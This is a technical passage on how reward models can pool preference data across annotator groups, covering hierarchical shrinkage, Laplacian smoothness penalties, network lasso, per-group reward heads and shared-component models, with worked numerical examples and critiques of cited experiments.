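Partial pooling applies to the adjustments, which are normally distributed around zero, with a separate standard deviation for age, ethnicity and politics estimated from the data. The prior for each standard deviation has a mean of only 0.08, so the fit starts from the assumption that groups are much alike. Adding the three effects also greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The study covers 22 groups, which form 96 combinations of age, ethnicity and politics across the two countries, and most combinations would be too small to model separately. However, this approach assumes that the effects add up. The model cannot capture, for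 example, a difference between older and younger Democrats that does not also exist between older and younger Republicans.

To rank chatbots for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues average the groups' adjustments, weighting each by the group's share of the census. A group's influence then depends on its size in the population, whereas under complete pooling it depends on how many comparisons the group supplied. Weighting by population is still a choice about whose preferences count, but the developer makes it openly and can change it without refitting the model.

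Age affected the chatbots' rankings most. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did better with older participants.

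Ranks can exaggerate these differences because many of the lower-ranked chatbots had nearly identical scores, so a small change in score could move them several places. As in PRISM, participants chose their own topics, which may explain some of the age effect.

The share of ties varied much more by question than by age. When participants chose an overall winner, ties rose from 9.7% among the youngest to 12.5% among the oldest. When asked which chatbot was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie 65% of the time. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences between chatbots in these areas. A developer who used this question to compare groups would have little information about their preferences, and shrinkage would make the groups look alike.

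### Preferences that differ only in strength

A hierarchical model can also let people agree on which response is better but differ in how consistently they choose it. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each annotator has a sensitivity $\beta$ and chooses the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in score. MixDPO, the method of Imai and colleagues, draws $\beta$ afresh for every comparison from a distribution that it learns during training. It builds on direct preference optimisation, in which a response's score is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained policy is to give it than the starting policy. The loss for each comparison is

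$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big],$$

with $\Delta$ now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

Averaging over $\beta$ makes the model less confident, so surprising choices affect it less. Suppose an annotator rejects the response the policy strongly favours, giving $\Delta = -20$. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, this choice adds 2.13 to the loss. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, which also average 0.1, the choice adds only 1.54.

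But $\beta$ is always positive, so the model can't represent two people who want opposite things. In the 70/30 example, where a large group mildly prefers A and a small group strongly prefers B, MixDPO would treat the votes for B as weak or noisy expressions of a shared preference for A. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences and not their direction. And because the method draws a new $\beta$ for every comparison, it can't identify annotators who are consistently less sensitive than others.

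Imai and colleagues tried two distributions for $\beta$, the lognormal and the gamma, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. On PRISM, the small model Pythia-2.8B won 51.1% of comparisons when trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation, 59.6% with the lognormal version and 62.3% with the gamma version. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the win rate was 69.3% with the ordinary method, about two points higher with the lognormal version and 58.2% with the gamma version.

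The gains are also less stable than they appear. In a fuller set of results in the paper's appendix, the ordinary method scored 58.7% on PRISM and the gamma version scored 64.0%, which halves the improvement. A lognormal distribution fixed in advance scored 63.5% there, and the learned distributions scored between 61% and 65%. Allowing for varied strength may help, but there is little evidence that it helps to learn the amount of variation from the data.

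### People within groups

Groups contain people who differ from one another, so a fuller model has three levels. Person $i$ in group $g$ has a gap $\theta_{gi}$, which varies around the group's mean, and the group means vary around the population's:

$$\theta_{gi} \sim N(\theta_g, \tau_P^2), \qquad \theta_g \sim N(\mu, \tau_G^2).$$

The fit pulls each person's estimate toward their group's mean and each group's estimate toward the population mean. Someone who has given no feedback gets their group's estimate. Suppose $\tau_P^2$ is 0.20, the group's mean is 1.1, and a person's own eight comparisons give an estimate of 2.0 with a sampling variance of 0.50. That person's data get a weight of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.50), or 0.29, and the final estimate is 1.36.

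The extra level also changes how much information a group's data provide. If $m$ people give $n$ comparisons each, the variance of the group's estimate is roughly $(\tau_P^2 + 4/n)/m$. With $\tau_P^2 = 0.20$ and $\tau_G^2 = 0.05$, 400 comparisons can lead to very different shrinkage weights depending on how many people gave them.

| Who gave the 400 comparisons | Variance of the group's estimate | Shrinkage weight for the group |
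|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 200 each | 0.110 | 0.31 |
| 10 people, 40 each | 0.030 | 0.63 |
| 100 people, 4 each | 0.012 | 0.81 |

A model without the personal level would use a variance of 0.01 and a weight of 0.83 in every row. In the first row, it would treat the tastes of two people as those of the whole group. HUMAINE's model has no personal level, although some participants took part several times, so its group estimates may be less certain than they appear.

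Comparing the two variances shows how much of the variation between people the groups account for, which is a fifth in this example. If $\tau_G^2$ were close to zero, the developer could drop the groups and pull each person's estimate directly toward the population mean. Estimating the two variances separately requires stable annotator identities and several comparisons from many of the annotators.

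### What the normal distribution assumes about unusual groups

The shrinkage formula pulls every group of a given size the same fraction of the way to the mean, however unusual the group is. This follows from the assumption that true gaps are normally distributed, which makes extreme groups very rare. With a mean of 0.8 and $\tau^2$ of 0.25, a true gap above 3.3 is more than five standard deviations above the mean and would occur in about one in 3.5 million groups. When a small group's data suggest such a gap, the model treats most of it as noise.

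Efron and Morris (1975) helped to popularise shrinkage in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, using data on 18 baseball players' batting averages. Pericchi and Perez (2026) recount in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* that shrinking the players' averages from their first 45 turns at bat improved the predictions for the rest of the season overall. But Roberto Clemente, who had started with an average of 0.400, was predicted to average 0.290 and finished with 0.346. The method had no way to allow for a player who really was exceptional. Increasing $\tau^2$ would not solve the problem, because it would reduce the pull on every player, including the ordinary ones who benefit from it.

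Pericchi and Perez recommend distributions with heavier tails, under which extreme groups are less surprising. With a double-exponential distribution, the pull stops growing once a group is far enough from the mean. With a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still, the pull shrinks toward zero as the distance grows. For a group with 40 comparisons in the earlier example, the normal distribution moves an estimate of 2.0 down by 0.34 and an estimate of 4.0 down by 0.91. A double-exponential distribution with the same variance would never move either by more than 0.28. In the baseball data, suitable heavy-tailed distributions gave smaller squared errors than the standard shrinkage method.

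Assuming the wrong distribution for the groups' true values can cancel the benefit of pooling. In simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), normal shrinkage did worse than no shrinkage when the true effects had very heavy tails. But a heavy-tailed distribution only keeps a group from being pulled too far toward the mean if the group's own data clearly set it apart. With eight comparisons, an unusual group looks much like an ordinary group whose sample is unusual by chance, and changing the distribution does not help tell them apart.

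## Penalising differences between similar groups

Eight comparisons are too few to show whether a group is unusual, but data from similar groups can help. If a few nurses seem to favour cautious medical answers, and hundreds of pharmacists and paramedics clearly do, the nurses' result is probably not chance. A smoothness penalty therefore pulls the nurses' estimate toward those of the groups linked to them in the similarity graph, rather than toward the average of all groups.

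As before, the fit minimises the groups' log losses $L_g$ plus $\lambda$ times the sum of squared differences between linked groups, each multiplied by its link's weight $w_{gh}$. The graph Laplacian $\mathbf{L}$, in bold to tell it apart from the losses, is a matrix with one row and one column per group. Its diagonal entry for group $g$ is the total weight of $g$'s links, and its entry for groups $g$ and $h$ is $-w_{gh}$. For four groups in a chain, with links of weight 1,

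$$\mathbf{L} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If each group has a single parameter and $\theta$ is the list of them, then

$$\sum_{g<h} w_{gh}(\theta_g-\theta_h)^2 = \theta^\top \mathbf{L}\,\theta.$$

With two groups, the right side expands to $w\theta_1^2 - 2w\theta_1\theta_2 + w\theta_2^2$, which equals $w(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$. When each group has many parameters, the penalty sums this expression over all of them.

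### How the penalty changes the estimates

The effect is easiest to see with squared error in place of the log loss. Let $y_g$ be the estimate from separate fitting, and suppose all groups have equally good data. The fit then minimises

$$\sum_g (y_g-\theta_g)^2 + \lambda\,\theta^\top\mathbf{L}\,\theta.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2(\theta - y) + 2\lambda\mathbf{L}\theta = 0$, so the final estimates are

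$$\tilde\theta = (\mathbf{I}+\lambda\mathbf{L})^{-1}y.$$

Written out for one group, this is

$$\tilde\theta_g = \frac{y_g + \lambda\sum_h w_{gh}\tilde\theta_h}{1+\lambda\sum_h w_{gh}}.$$

Each group's final estimate is a weighted average of the estimate from its own data and its neighbours' final estimates. A group with many neighbours therefore gives less weight to its own data than a group with few, which a developer may not intend.

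The eigenvectors of $\mathbf{L}$ show which disagreements survive. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the groups that $\mathbf{L}$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\mu$ is the scaling factor. If the separate estimates form such a pattern, then $(\mathbf{I}+\lambda\mathbf{L})y = (1+\lambda\mu)y$, so

$$\tilde\theta = \frac{y}{1+\lambda\mu}.$$

Any set of estimates is a sum of these patterns, and the penalty multiplies each one by $1/(1+\lambda\mu)$. Patterns that change a lot across links have large eigenvalues and shrink the most. Valko (2016) explains in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures* that values varying little between linked nodes consist mostly of the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues. The pattern in which all groups are equal has an eigenvalue of zero, so the penalty leaves the average across groups unchanged.

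### A chain of four groups

Suppose the four groups in the chain are age bands and the parameter is again the score gap in favour of a direct medical answer. The chain has four patterns.

| Pattern across the four groups | Eigenvalue $\mu$ | Share kept at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | 0.59 | 63% |
| 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 | 2.00 | 33% |
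| 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 | 3.41 | 23% |

If the two younger bands favour the direct answer and the two older bands oppose it, with separate estimates of (1, 1, −1, −1), the smoothed estimates are (0.71, 0.43, −0.43, −0.71). If the bands alternate, with separate estimates of (1, −1, 1, −1), the smoothed estimates are (0.43, −0.14, 0.14, −0.43). Smoothing shrinks the alternating estimates more, even though in both cases half the bands favour the direct answer and half oppose it equally strongly. In the alternating case, the second band's estimated probability of choosing the direct answer rises from 27% to 46%, which makes the band look almost indifferent.

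The penalty shrinks disagreement between blocs less because only one of the three links joins groups that disagree, compared with all three in the alternating case. The pattern in the second row of the table accounts for 85% of the squared size of the bloc estimates, and the pattern in the last row accounts for 85% of the squared size of the alternating ones. The contrast grows with the length of the chain. With 20 groups and the same $\lambda$, the smoothest pattern of disagreement keeps 98% of its size and the roughest keeps 20%.

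This is sensible if sharp differences between neighbours are usually noise. But the penalty shrinks them whether or not they are noise, so it also blurs the boundary between real blocs. The gap between the second and third bands falls from 2 to 0.86, and the first and second bands, whose data were identical, now differ by 0.29.

The inverse matrix shows how much each band's data affects every band's final estimate. The first band's estimate is weighted 62% on its own data, 24% on the second band's, 10% on the third's and 5% on the fourth's.

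With the real log loss, these numbers also depend on the amount of data. When choices are near even, the log loss over $n$ comparisons is approximately $(n/8)(\theta-y)^2$ plus a constant. If each group supplied 40 comparisons, $\lambda=1$ in the example corresponds to $\lambda=5$ in the log-loss objective. With 400 comparisons each and the same $\lambda=5$, the roughest pattern would keep 75% of its size instead of 23%. If group sizes differ, the estimate for a group with two links is a weighted average of its own data and its neighbours' final estimates. At $\lambda=5$, the weight on its own data is 9% with 8 comparisons, 33% with 40 and 83% with 400.

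### Linking every group to every other

Now suppose a developer links all $K$ groups to one another with a weight of 1. Every pattern that averages zero then has the same eigenvalue, $K$, so the penalty damps all disagreements equally:

$$\tilde\theta_g = \bar y + \frac{y_g-\bar y}{1+\lambda K},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the separate estimates. This is shrinkage toward a common mean, with a shrinkage weight of $1/(1+\lambda K)$. With four groups and $\lambda = 1$, the bloc and alternating estimates would both shrink to a fifth of their size.

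The hierarchical fit in the previous section linked every group to a common centre. Tuck and colleagues note that linking all groups to one another gives the same fit as linking them to a centre, if the centre is an invented group with no data. In the log-loss objective, a penalty strength of $\lambda$ then corresponds to a between-group variance of $1/(2\lambda K)$.

A developer can also arrange invented groups in a tree, linking each country to an empty node for its region and each region to an empty node for the world. The estimate for a country with little feedback then depends mainly on feedback from its region, and the developer doesn't have to decide which pairs of countries are alike.

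### The penalty as a prior belief

Adding a squared penalty to a log loss is the same as assuming a normal prior distribution for the parameters and looking for their most probable values. Under this prior, the parameters of linked groups are positively correlated. *Laplacian Kernelized Bandit*, by Shuang Wu and Arash Amini, extends the idea from parameters to whole reward functions. Let $f_g(x)$ be group $g$'s score for item $x$. They combine two penalties,

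$$\sum_{g<h} w_{gh}\lVert f_g-f_h\rVert^2 + \rho\sum_g\lVert f_g\rVert^2,$$

where the double bars measure how complex a function is. The second term is necessary because the first doesn't restrict a change that all groups share.

Their theorem states that this sum equals the squared size of a single function of both item and group, measured with the kernel

$$K\big((x,g),(x',h)\big) = \big[(\mathbf{L}+\rho\mathbf{I})^{-1}\big]_{gh}\,K_x(x,x').$$

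A kernel gives the covariance between any two values of an unknown function. Here the covariance between group $g$'s score for one item and group $h$'s score for another is the product of a number reflecting how closely the graph connects the groups, counting indirect paths, and a number reflecting how similar the items are. In the chain with $\rho = 1$, the correlation between the first and second groups' scores for the same item is 0.44, and the correlation between the first and fourth groups' scores is 0.08.

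A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which any finite set of values is jointly normal. If people give numerical ratings with normal noise, the function that minimises squared error plus the penalty is exactly the average prediction of the Gaussian process with this kernel. If people make choices instead, the fitted function is the most probable one but not the average. Wu and Amini acknowledge that the theorem essentially follows from earlier results, including Smola and Kondor's 2003 work on kernels and graphs.

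The prior lets a developer calculate how uncertain each estimate is. In the squared-error version of the chain, with a noise variance of 0.1 per group, smoothing at $\lambda = 1$ cuts the variance for the second group to 0.048. This figure depends on the links and the amount of data but not on whether the neighbours agree. In the alternating case, the second group's estimate moves from −1, with a standard error of 0.32, to −0.14, with a standard error of 0.22. The group's opposition to the direct answer was clear from its own data but disappears after smoothing, even though the estimate looks more certain. A developer should therefore compare the smoothed estimates with the separate ones before trusting the smaller standard errors.

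Wu and Amini tested their method on a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks an item for a user and sees only that user's reward for it. They measured regret, which is how far the total reward falls short of what the best available items would have given. This table gives average regret after 3,000 rounds.

| Method | 20 users | 200 users |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear model with user graph | 627 | 1,158 |
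| Linear model with user graph | 1,093 | 1,432 |
| Separate linear model per user | 1,118 | 1,527 |
| One linear model for all users | 2,361 | 1,439 |
| One nonlinear model for all users | 2,222 | 1,445 |

The users were simulated, and the researchers drew their reward functions from the same kernel that the best method uses, which favours that method. The comparison also lacks a separate nonlinear model for each user, so it can't show how much of the gain in the first row comes from the graph and how much from combining individual models with nonlinearity. For the linear models, adding the graph reduced regret by only 2% with 20 users, well within the margin of error, and by 6% with 200. Complete pooling went from far worse than separate models to slightly better as the number of users grew, because each of the 200 users had only about 15 rounds.

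### What links can gain and lose

The linear graph method in the table comes from *A Gang of Bandits* by Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zappella (2013). In their model, user $i$'s expected reward for an item is $u_i^\top x$, where $x$ describes the item and $u_i$ is the user's unknown list of preferences. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$2\sqrt{T\Big(2\sigma^2\ln\frac{|M_T|}{\delta}+2S\Big)(1+B^2)\ln|M_T|},$$

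$$S = \sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\sum_{\text{links}}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise, $B$ is the largest length of an item's description, and $|M_T|$ is the determinant of a matrix that accumulates the data. Roughly, $\ln|M_T|$ measures how much the system has to learn.

Links between users reduce $\ln|M_T|$ but can increase $S$. With 100 users, 10,000 rounds and 25-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, the formula of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues limits $\ln|M_T|$ to about 4,000 without links and about 190 with links between all users. If the users' preferences are identical, the extra term in $S$ is zero, so the links don't increase $S$. If their preferences are unrelated and each $u_i$ has length 1, linking everyone raises $S$ from 100 to 10,000.

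In one experiment, the researchers simulated four groups of 25 users with identical preferences within each group, then added and deleted links at random. The graph method coped well with noisy rewards, but when rewards were fairly reliable, its performance fell as the graph became less accurate. In another experiment, they used friendship networks from the music service Last.fm and the bookmarking site Delicious. On both sites, the graph methods beat separate models and a single shared model, and simplifying the graph helped further. Merging each cluster of users into one node worked best on Last.fm, where many people listened to the same artists, while deleting the links between clusters tended to work best on Delicious, where tastes varied more.

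Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues took their kernel from multi-task learning, in which related tasks are learned together. Evgeniou, Micchelli and Pontil had published work on this in 2004. Statisticians had long fitted separate models to different categories of people, a practice called stratification. Tuck and colleagues added the Laplacian penalty to stratified models and tested it on several ordinary prediction problems, choosing the link weights by hand.

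| Prediction and error measure | Categories | Separate fitting | Complete pooling | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma, share misclassified | 134 | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| Mesothelioma, log loss | 134 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| US Senate elections, log loss | 1,050 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| House prices, typical error in log price | 2,500 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Chicago crime counts, log loss | 3,494,400 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

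Diagnosing mesothelioma, a cancer, is the closest task to reward modelling because it uses logistic regression with a separate model for each sex and age. Its result is also the weakest, because the test set had only about 32 patients, so the difference between 27% and 30% is about one patient, and complete pooling had the better log loss. The Senate result is more impressive because the model had no data for the two test years and predicted them entirely from earlier elections in each state and the states bordering it.

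A developer can also save parameters by dropping the rough patterns, rather than damping them with a penalty, and describing all groups' models as combinations of the few smoothest patterns. *Eigen-Stratified Models* (2020) develops this approach for cases with many categories, such as a model for each day of the year. With few groups, it can make a model predict the opposite of what a group prefers. For example, if a developer kept only the two smoothest patterns in the chain of four, the second group's value in the alternating case would go from −1 to 0.21.

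All these methods take the link weights as given, except that *Joint Graph Learning and Model Fitting in Laplacian Regularized Stratified Models* (2023) fits the weights and the models together.

### Keeping sharp boundaries

The squared penalty spreads a sudden change over several links. A different penalty uses the differences themselves:

$$\lambda\sum_{g<h} w_{gh}\lVert\theta_g-\theta_h\rVert.$$

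Hallac, Leskovec and Boyd (2015), in *Network Lasso*, show that this makes many linked groups' models exactly equal, so the groups form clusters and models differ only between clusters. For the chain with squared-error losses and $\lambda=1$, the two penalties give these results.

| Separate estimates | Squared differences | Absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.71, 0.43, −0.43, −0.71 | 0.75, 0.75, −0.75, −0.75 |
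| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.43, −0.14, 0.14, −0.43 | 0.50, 0, 0, −0.50 |

The absolute penalty keeps the boundary between the blocs sharp and leaves groups within a bloc identical. It distorts the results for the alternating groups even more than the squared penalty does, because it completely removes the disagreement between the middle two. The same $\lambda$ doesn't make both penalties equally strong, but this qualitative difference remains at other settings.

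As $\lambda$ grows, the squared penalty brings the groups' models closer together but usually never makes them equal. The absolute penalty makes all groups equal at a finite $\lambda$, which is 4 for the blocs and 2 for the alternating groups. A group without data gets a weighted average of its neighbours under the squared penalty and, for a single parameter, a weighted median under the absolute one. If it has equal links to three groups with gaps of 1, 1 and −1, its estimate is 0.33 with the squared penalty and 1 with the absolute penalty.

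Hallac and colleagues simulated 1,000 classifiers in 20 hidden groups, with identical true classifiers within each group. Each classifier had 50 features but only 25 training examples, and 28% of the links joined classifiers from different groups. Separate fitting predicted 65.9% of test cases correctly, complete pooling 57.1% and the network lasso 86.7%. The penalty thus worked well despite many wrong links, though in a simulation where the true classifiers formed exact clusters.

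The penalty still pulls clusters toward each other after they separate, so the blocs in the chain end up at 0.75 instead of 1. Hallac and colleagues reduced this pull with a penalty that grows more and more slowly as the difference increases. This raised accuracy to 87.9%, but fitting with this penalty may not find the best solution.

The absolute penalty makes sense when the developer expects annotators to fall into a few distinct groups, perhaps because they worked from different instructions. The squared penalty suits gradual change, such as preferences that shift with age. Tuck and colleagues write that the squared penalty was enough in most practical settings they had seen, but they don't report a comparison. Two groups with identical models under the absolute penalty may still have different preferences, because the models come out identical when the difference in the groups' data is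 too small to outweigh the penalty.

### Training a reward model with one head per group

In a neural reward model, a developer can give each group its own final layer (the head) and have all groups share the rest of the network (the body), which produces the features $\phi(x,y)$. Group $g$'s score is $r_g(x,y)=\theta_g^\top\phi(x,y)$. With 4,096 features, each extra group adds only 4,096 parameters to a model with billions.

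To train the heads, the developer can proceed as follows.

1. Fit an ordinary reward model with one head to everyone's comparisons.
2. Freeze the body and give each group a copy of the head.
3. Assemble a few thousand pairs of responses that cover the topics in the data. These common pairs are for comparing the heads with one another, so nobody has to label them.
4. At each training step, draw a batch of labelled comparisons at random from the whole dataset and score each one with the head of the group that made it. Then score a batch of common pairs with all the heads.
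5. Update the heads to reduce the average log loss plus $\lambda/N$ times the smoothness penalty, where $N$ is the total number of labelled comparisons.
6. Continue until this combined loss stops falling, then check each group's predictions on comparisons kept out of training.

Dividing $\lambda$ by $N$ keeps the balance of the original objective, in which the losses are sums over comparisons. Averaging the loss within each group first would give small groups equal weight, but the penalty would then affect a group with 20 comparisons no more than a group with 2,000, so the small group would lose most of the benefit of pooling.

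If the body is frozen and the penalty uses squared differences, the combined loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Stopping training too soon is still a problem, because all the heads start from the pooled one and will look alike until they have moved away from it, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

If the developer also trains the body, the loss is no longer convex. Tuck and colleagues warn that with non-convex losses the result depends heavily on the starting point, though they say the method can still work well. But a frozen body trained mostly on large groups' choices may lack features that matter to a small group.

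### Comparing predictions instead of parameters

The simplest penalty for step 5, which compares the heads' parameters directly, is a poor measure of how differently two heads behave. Suppose two heads' weights differ by 1 on a feature that changes by only 0.01 between responses, and by 0.1 on a feature that changes by 5. The first difference moves the predicted score gap by 0.01 and the second moves it by 0.5, but a penalty on squared parameter differences is 100 times as large for the first.

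When the groups share a trainable body, training can reduce the penalty without making their predictions any more alike. If the body multiplies all its features by 10 and the heads divide their weights by 10, every score stays the same but the penalty falls by a factor of 100. If each group has its own full network, even identical predictions can come from very different parameters, because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary.

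It is safer to compare the heads' predictions on the common pairs. Let $\Delta_g(m)$ be the score difference that group $g$'s head predicts for the two responses in pair $m$. With $M$ pairs, the penalty is

$$\sum_{g<h} w_{gh}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\Delta_g(m)-\Delta_h(m)\big)^2.$$

Using the difference between two responses to the same prompt removes the arbitrary zero level of each group's scores. For linear heads, the penalty equals

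$$\sum_{g<h} w_{gh}\,(\theta_g-\theta_h)^\top\mathbf{C}\,(\theta_g-\theta_h),$$

where $\mathbf{C}$ records how much the features vary, alone and together, between the responses in a pair. The chain results carry over, because the penalty still uses the Laplacian but applies it to predictions.

This version also lets the developer choose where two groups should be alike. For example, the developer might link nurses and doctors strongly on pairs about writing style and weakly on pairs about medical risk. But the penalty only compares heads on the kinds of responses in the common pairs. If none of the pairs involves religion, the heads can differ freely on religious content, and the penalty gives small groups little help there. The pairs should therefore cover every kind of response the reward model will have to score.

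### Groups that choose with different consistency

Score gaps in a Bradley–Terry model reflect how consistently people choose, so the penalty can be large even when two groups differ only in how careful their annotators are. Suppose group A has score gaps of 2 and 1 on two pairs of responses, and group B ranks the responses the same way but has gaps of 1 and 0.5. The squared differences between their gaps add up to 1.25. For two other groups that lean slightly in opposite directions on both pairs, with gaps of 0.2 and −0.2, the sum is 0.32, so the penalty is about four times as large for the two groups that agree.

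The developer could rescale each group's predicted differences to have the same typical size on the common pairs before comparing them. Groups A and B would then match exactly. But if B chose less consistently because it cared less, rescaling would hide a real difference in strength of preference. Rescaling also makes the loss non-convex, and a small group's scale is hard to estimate. Giving each group a free sensitivity parameter without fixing the scale doesn't work either, because training could shrink all the scores to reduce the penalty and raise the sensitivities to compensate.

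If the extra noise comes from random clicking, the developer can model it directly. Let $\varepsilon_g$ be the share of group $g$'s choices that are random, so that the probability of choosing the first response is

$$(1-\varepsilon_g)\,\sigma(\Delta_g)+\frac{\varepsilon_g}{2}.$$

If 20% of clicks are random, annotators with a true gap of 2 choose the first response 80% of the time instead of 88%, and an ordinary fit would estimate a gap of 1.4. Comparisons with a clear right answer, such as a correct sum against a wrong one, can reveal $\varepsilon_g$. The penalty then applies to the corrected gaps, which still include real differences in strength.

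### Missing tests on reward models

None of the experiments above fitted a language-model reward model with a smoothness penalty across groups of human annotators. They involved medical records, elections, house sales, crime counts, two websites and simulated data. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) applies $(\mathbf{I}+\lambda\mathbf{L})^{-1}$ to a reward model's scores, but it links similar responses rather than groups of people.

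The tests on other problems also don't show how much the links contribute. Tuck and colleagues and Hallac and colleagues compared their graphs with separate fitting and complete pooling, but not with shrinkage toward a common mean, which needs no graph. Some of the gains in their experiments could come from partial pooling of any kind. A test on reward models should include that comparison and a graph with the same links shuffled among the groups. If the model predicted people's choices just as well with the shuffled graph, the developer's beliefs about which groups are alike would not have improved its predictions.

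## Sharing learned features across groups

A smoothness penalty allows each group any model but discourages differences between linked groups. Another way to pool data is to restrict the models so that every group's reward is a mixture of a few shared components. One component might reward short answers and another cautious ones. Comparisons from all groups train the components, and each group needs only enough data to set its own mixture weights.

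With linear scores, the parameters of group $g$ are

$$\theta_g = B\,w_g,$$

where the $K$ columns of $B$ are the components and $w_g$ lists the group's weights. With 4,096 features and 30 groups, separate fitting has 122,880 parameters. With four components, $B$ has 16,384 and the weights add only 120. Another group would add four parameters instead of 4,096.

In an invented example with two components, the first scores the direct medical answer 2 points higher than the cautious answer, and the second scores it 1 point lower. A group with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a score gap of 1.4 and chooses the direct answer 80% of the time. A group with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 has a gap of −0.7 and chooses it 33% of the time. Once the developer has the components, they can find a new group's weights by logistic regression with only $K$ inputs, the components' score differences for each pair of responses.

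Different components can produce exactly the same rewards, so a component need not match anything people would recognise as a value.

### SharedRep-RLHF

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses this model for groups that the developer already knows. A shared layer on top of a language model computes the component scores, and one output per group combines them using non-negative weights that add up to one. The method fits $B$ and all the weights together by minimising the log loss over everyone's comparisons. The baseline, MaxMin-RLHF, fits each group's reward model separately. Both methods then train the policy to help the group it serves worst.

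Their argument for sharing rests on two error bounds. If $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ the number from group $g$, the bounds are proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N_g}} \;\;\text{(separate)}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}} \;\;\text{(shared)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and a small regularisation term is left out. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, the shared bound is ten times smaller. Every comparison carries information about $B$, including about features that hardly vary in the minority's own comparisons.

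But the shared bound can't be right for very small groups. A group with no comparisons could have any weights, and other people's feedback wouldn't reveal them. The proof switches from each group's error on its own comparisons to its error on everyone's without justifying the change. A rough count of parameters gives a more realistic squared error, proportional to $dK/N + K/N_g$. With 4,096 features, four components, 100,000 comparisons in total and 100 from the group, this is 0.16 + 0.04, compared with 41 for separate fitting. Sharing can still reduce the error greatly, but the second term shrinks only when the group itself provides more comparisons.

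Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method with simulated groups. In one task, a small language model continued film reviews from IMDb. The majority wanted short text, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment and a little about brevity. In another task, a model solved school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted elaborate step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often responses scored higher on the minority's preferences than those from a policy trained on the true scores.

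| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The largest gain from sharing, about 20 percentage points, was in maths with a 5% minority. This figure probably overstates the benefit, since separate fitting did far worse there than with a 1% minority, which had only a fifth as much data. In maths, separate fitting did better than sharing once the minority supplied 15% or more of the data. On reviews, sharing helped at every minority size tested. In a further test on dialogue, sharing raised the minority's win rate by only one or two points.

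It is also unclear why sharing helped. The experiments had only two groups, and the models used two components for reviews and 16 for maths. With at least as many components as groups, $\theta_g = Bw_g$ imposes no restriction, because each group can have its own component, so the best fit is the same as with separate fitting. The gains may come from the training process, since each update to the shared layer for the majority also changes the minority's scores. Consistent with this, 32 components gave the minority its highest average score on the reviews, although two groups need at most two. A test of the theory would need many more groups than components. The experiments also used neither a smoothness penalty nor shrinkage toward a common mean.

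### Fitting a new person from a few answers

The saving is substantial when there are many people and few components. In LoRe (Bose et al., 2025), people share a language model and $K$ reward heads, and only the $K$ mixing weights are personal. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses this approach to keep an AI system up to date as values change. The system keeps its reward heads fixed and fits each new participant's weights by logistic regression. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a person's weights in a similar model.

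Ten comparisons still give very noisy estimates of a person's weights. If the components' score differences are uncorrelated and have a typical size of 1, and choices are near even, each weight has a standard error of about 0.63. A developer can reduce the error by shrinking the weights toward their average across people, as the hierarchical model does with score gaps.

LoRe allows only non-negative weights that add up to one. If one component favours direct answers, the model needs another that penalises them to represent someone who dislikes them. Freedman drops the restriction, so the same component can have a positive weight for one person and a negative weight for another. In her simulated population, the typical weight on equality is −1.0 for 16th-century traditionalists and 1.2 for 21st-century progressives.

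PAL (Pluralistic Alignment) gives each person an ideal point and scores a response by how close it comes to that point. Each ideal point is a weighted combination of prototype points that the whole population shares. The personal part is again a short list of weights, which a few training steps can fit for a new person. An ideal point can represent someone who prefers medium-length answers, whereas a score that is linear in length always favours one extreme.

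### Sharing half of an adapter

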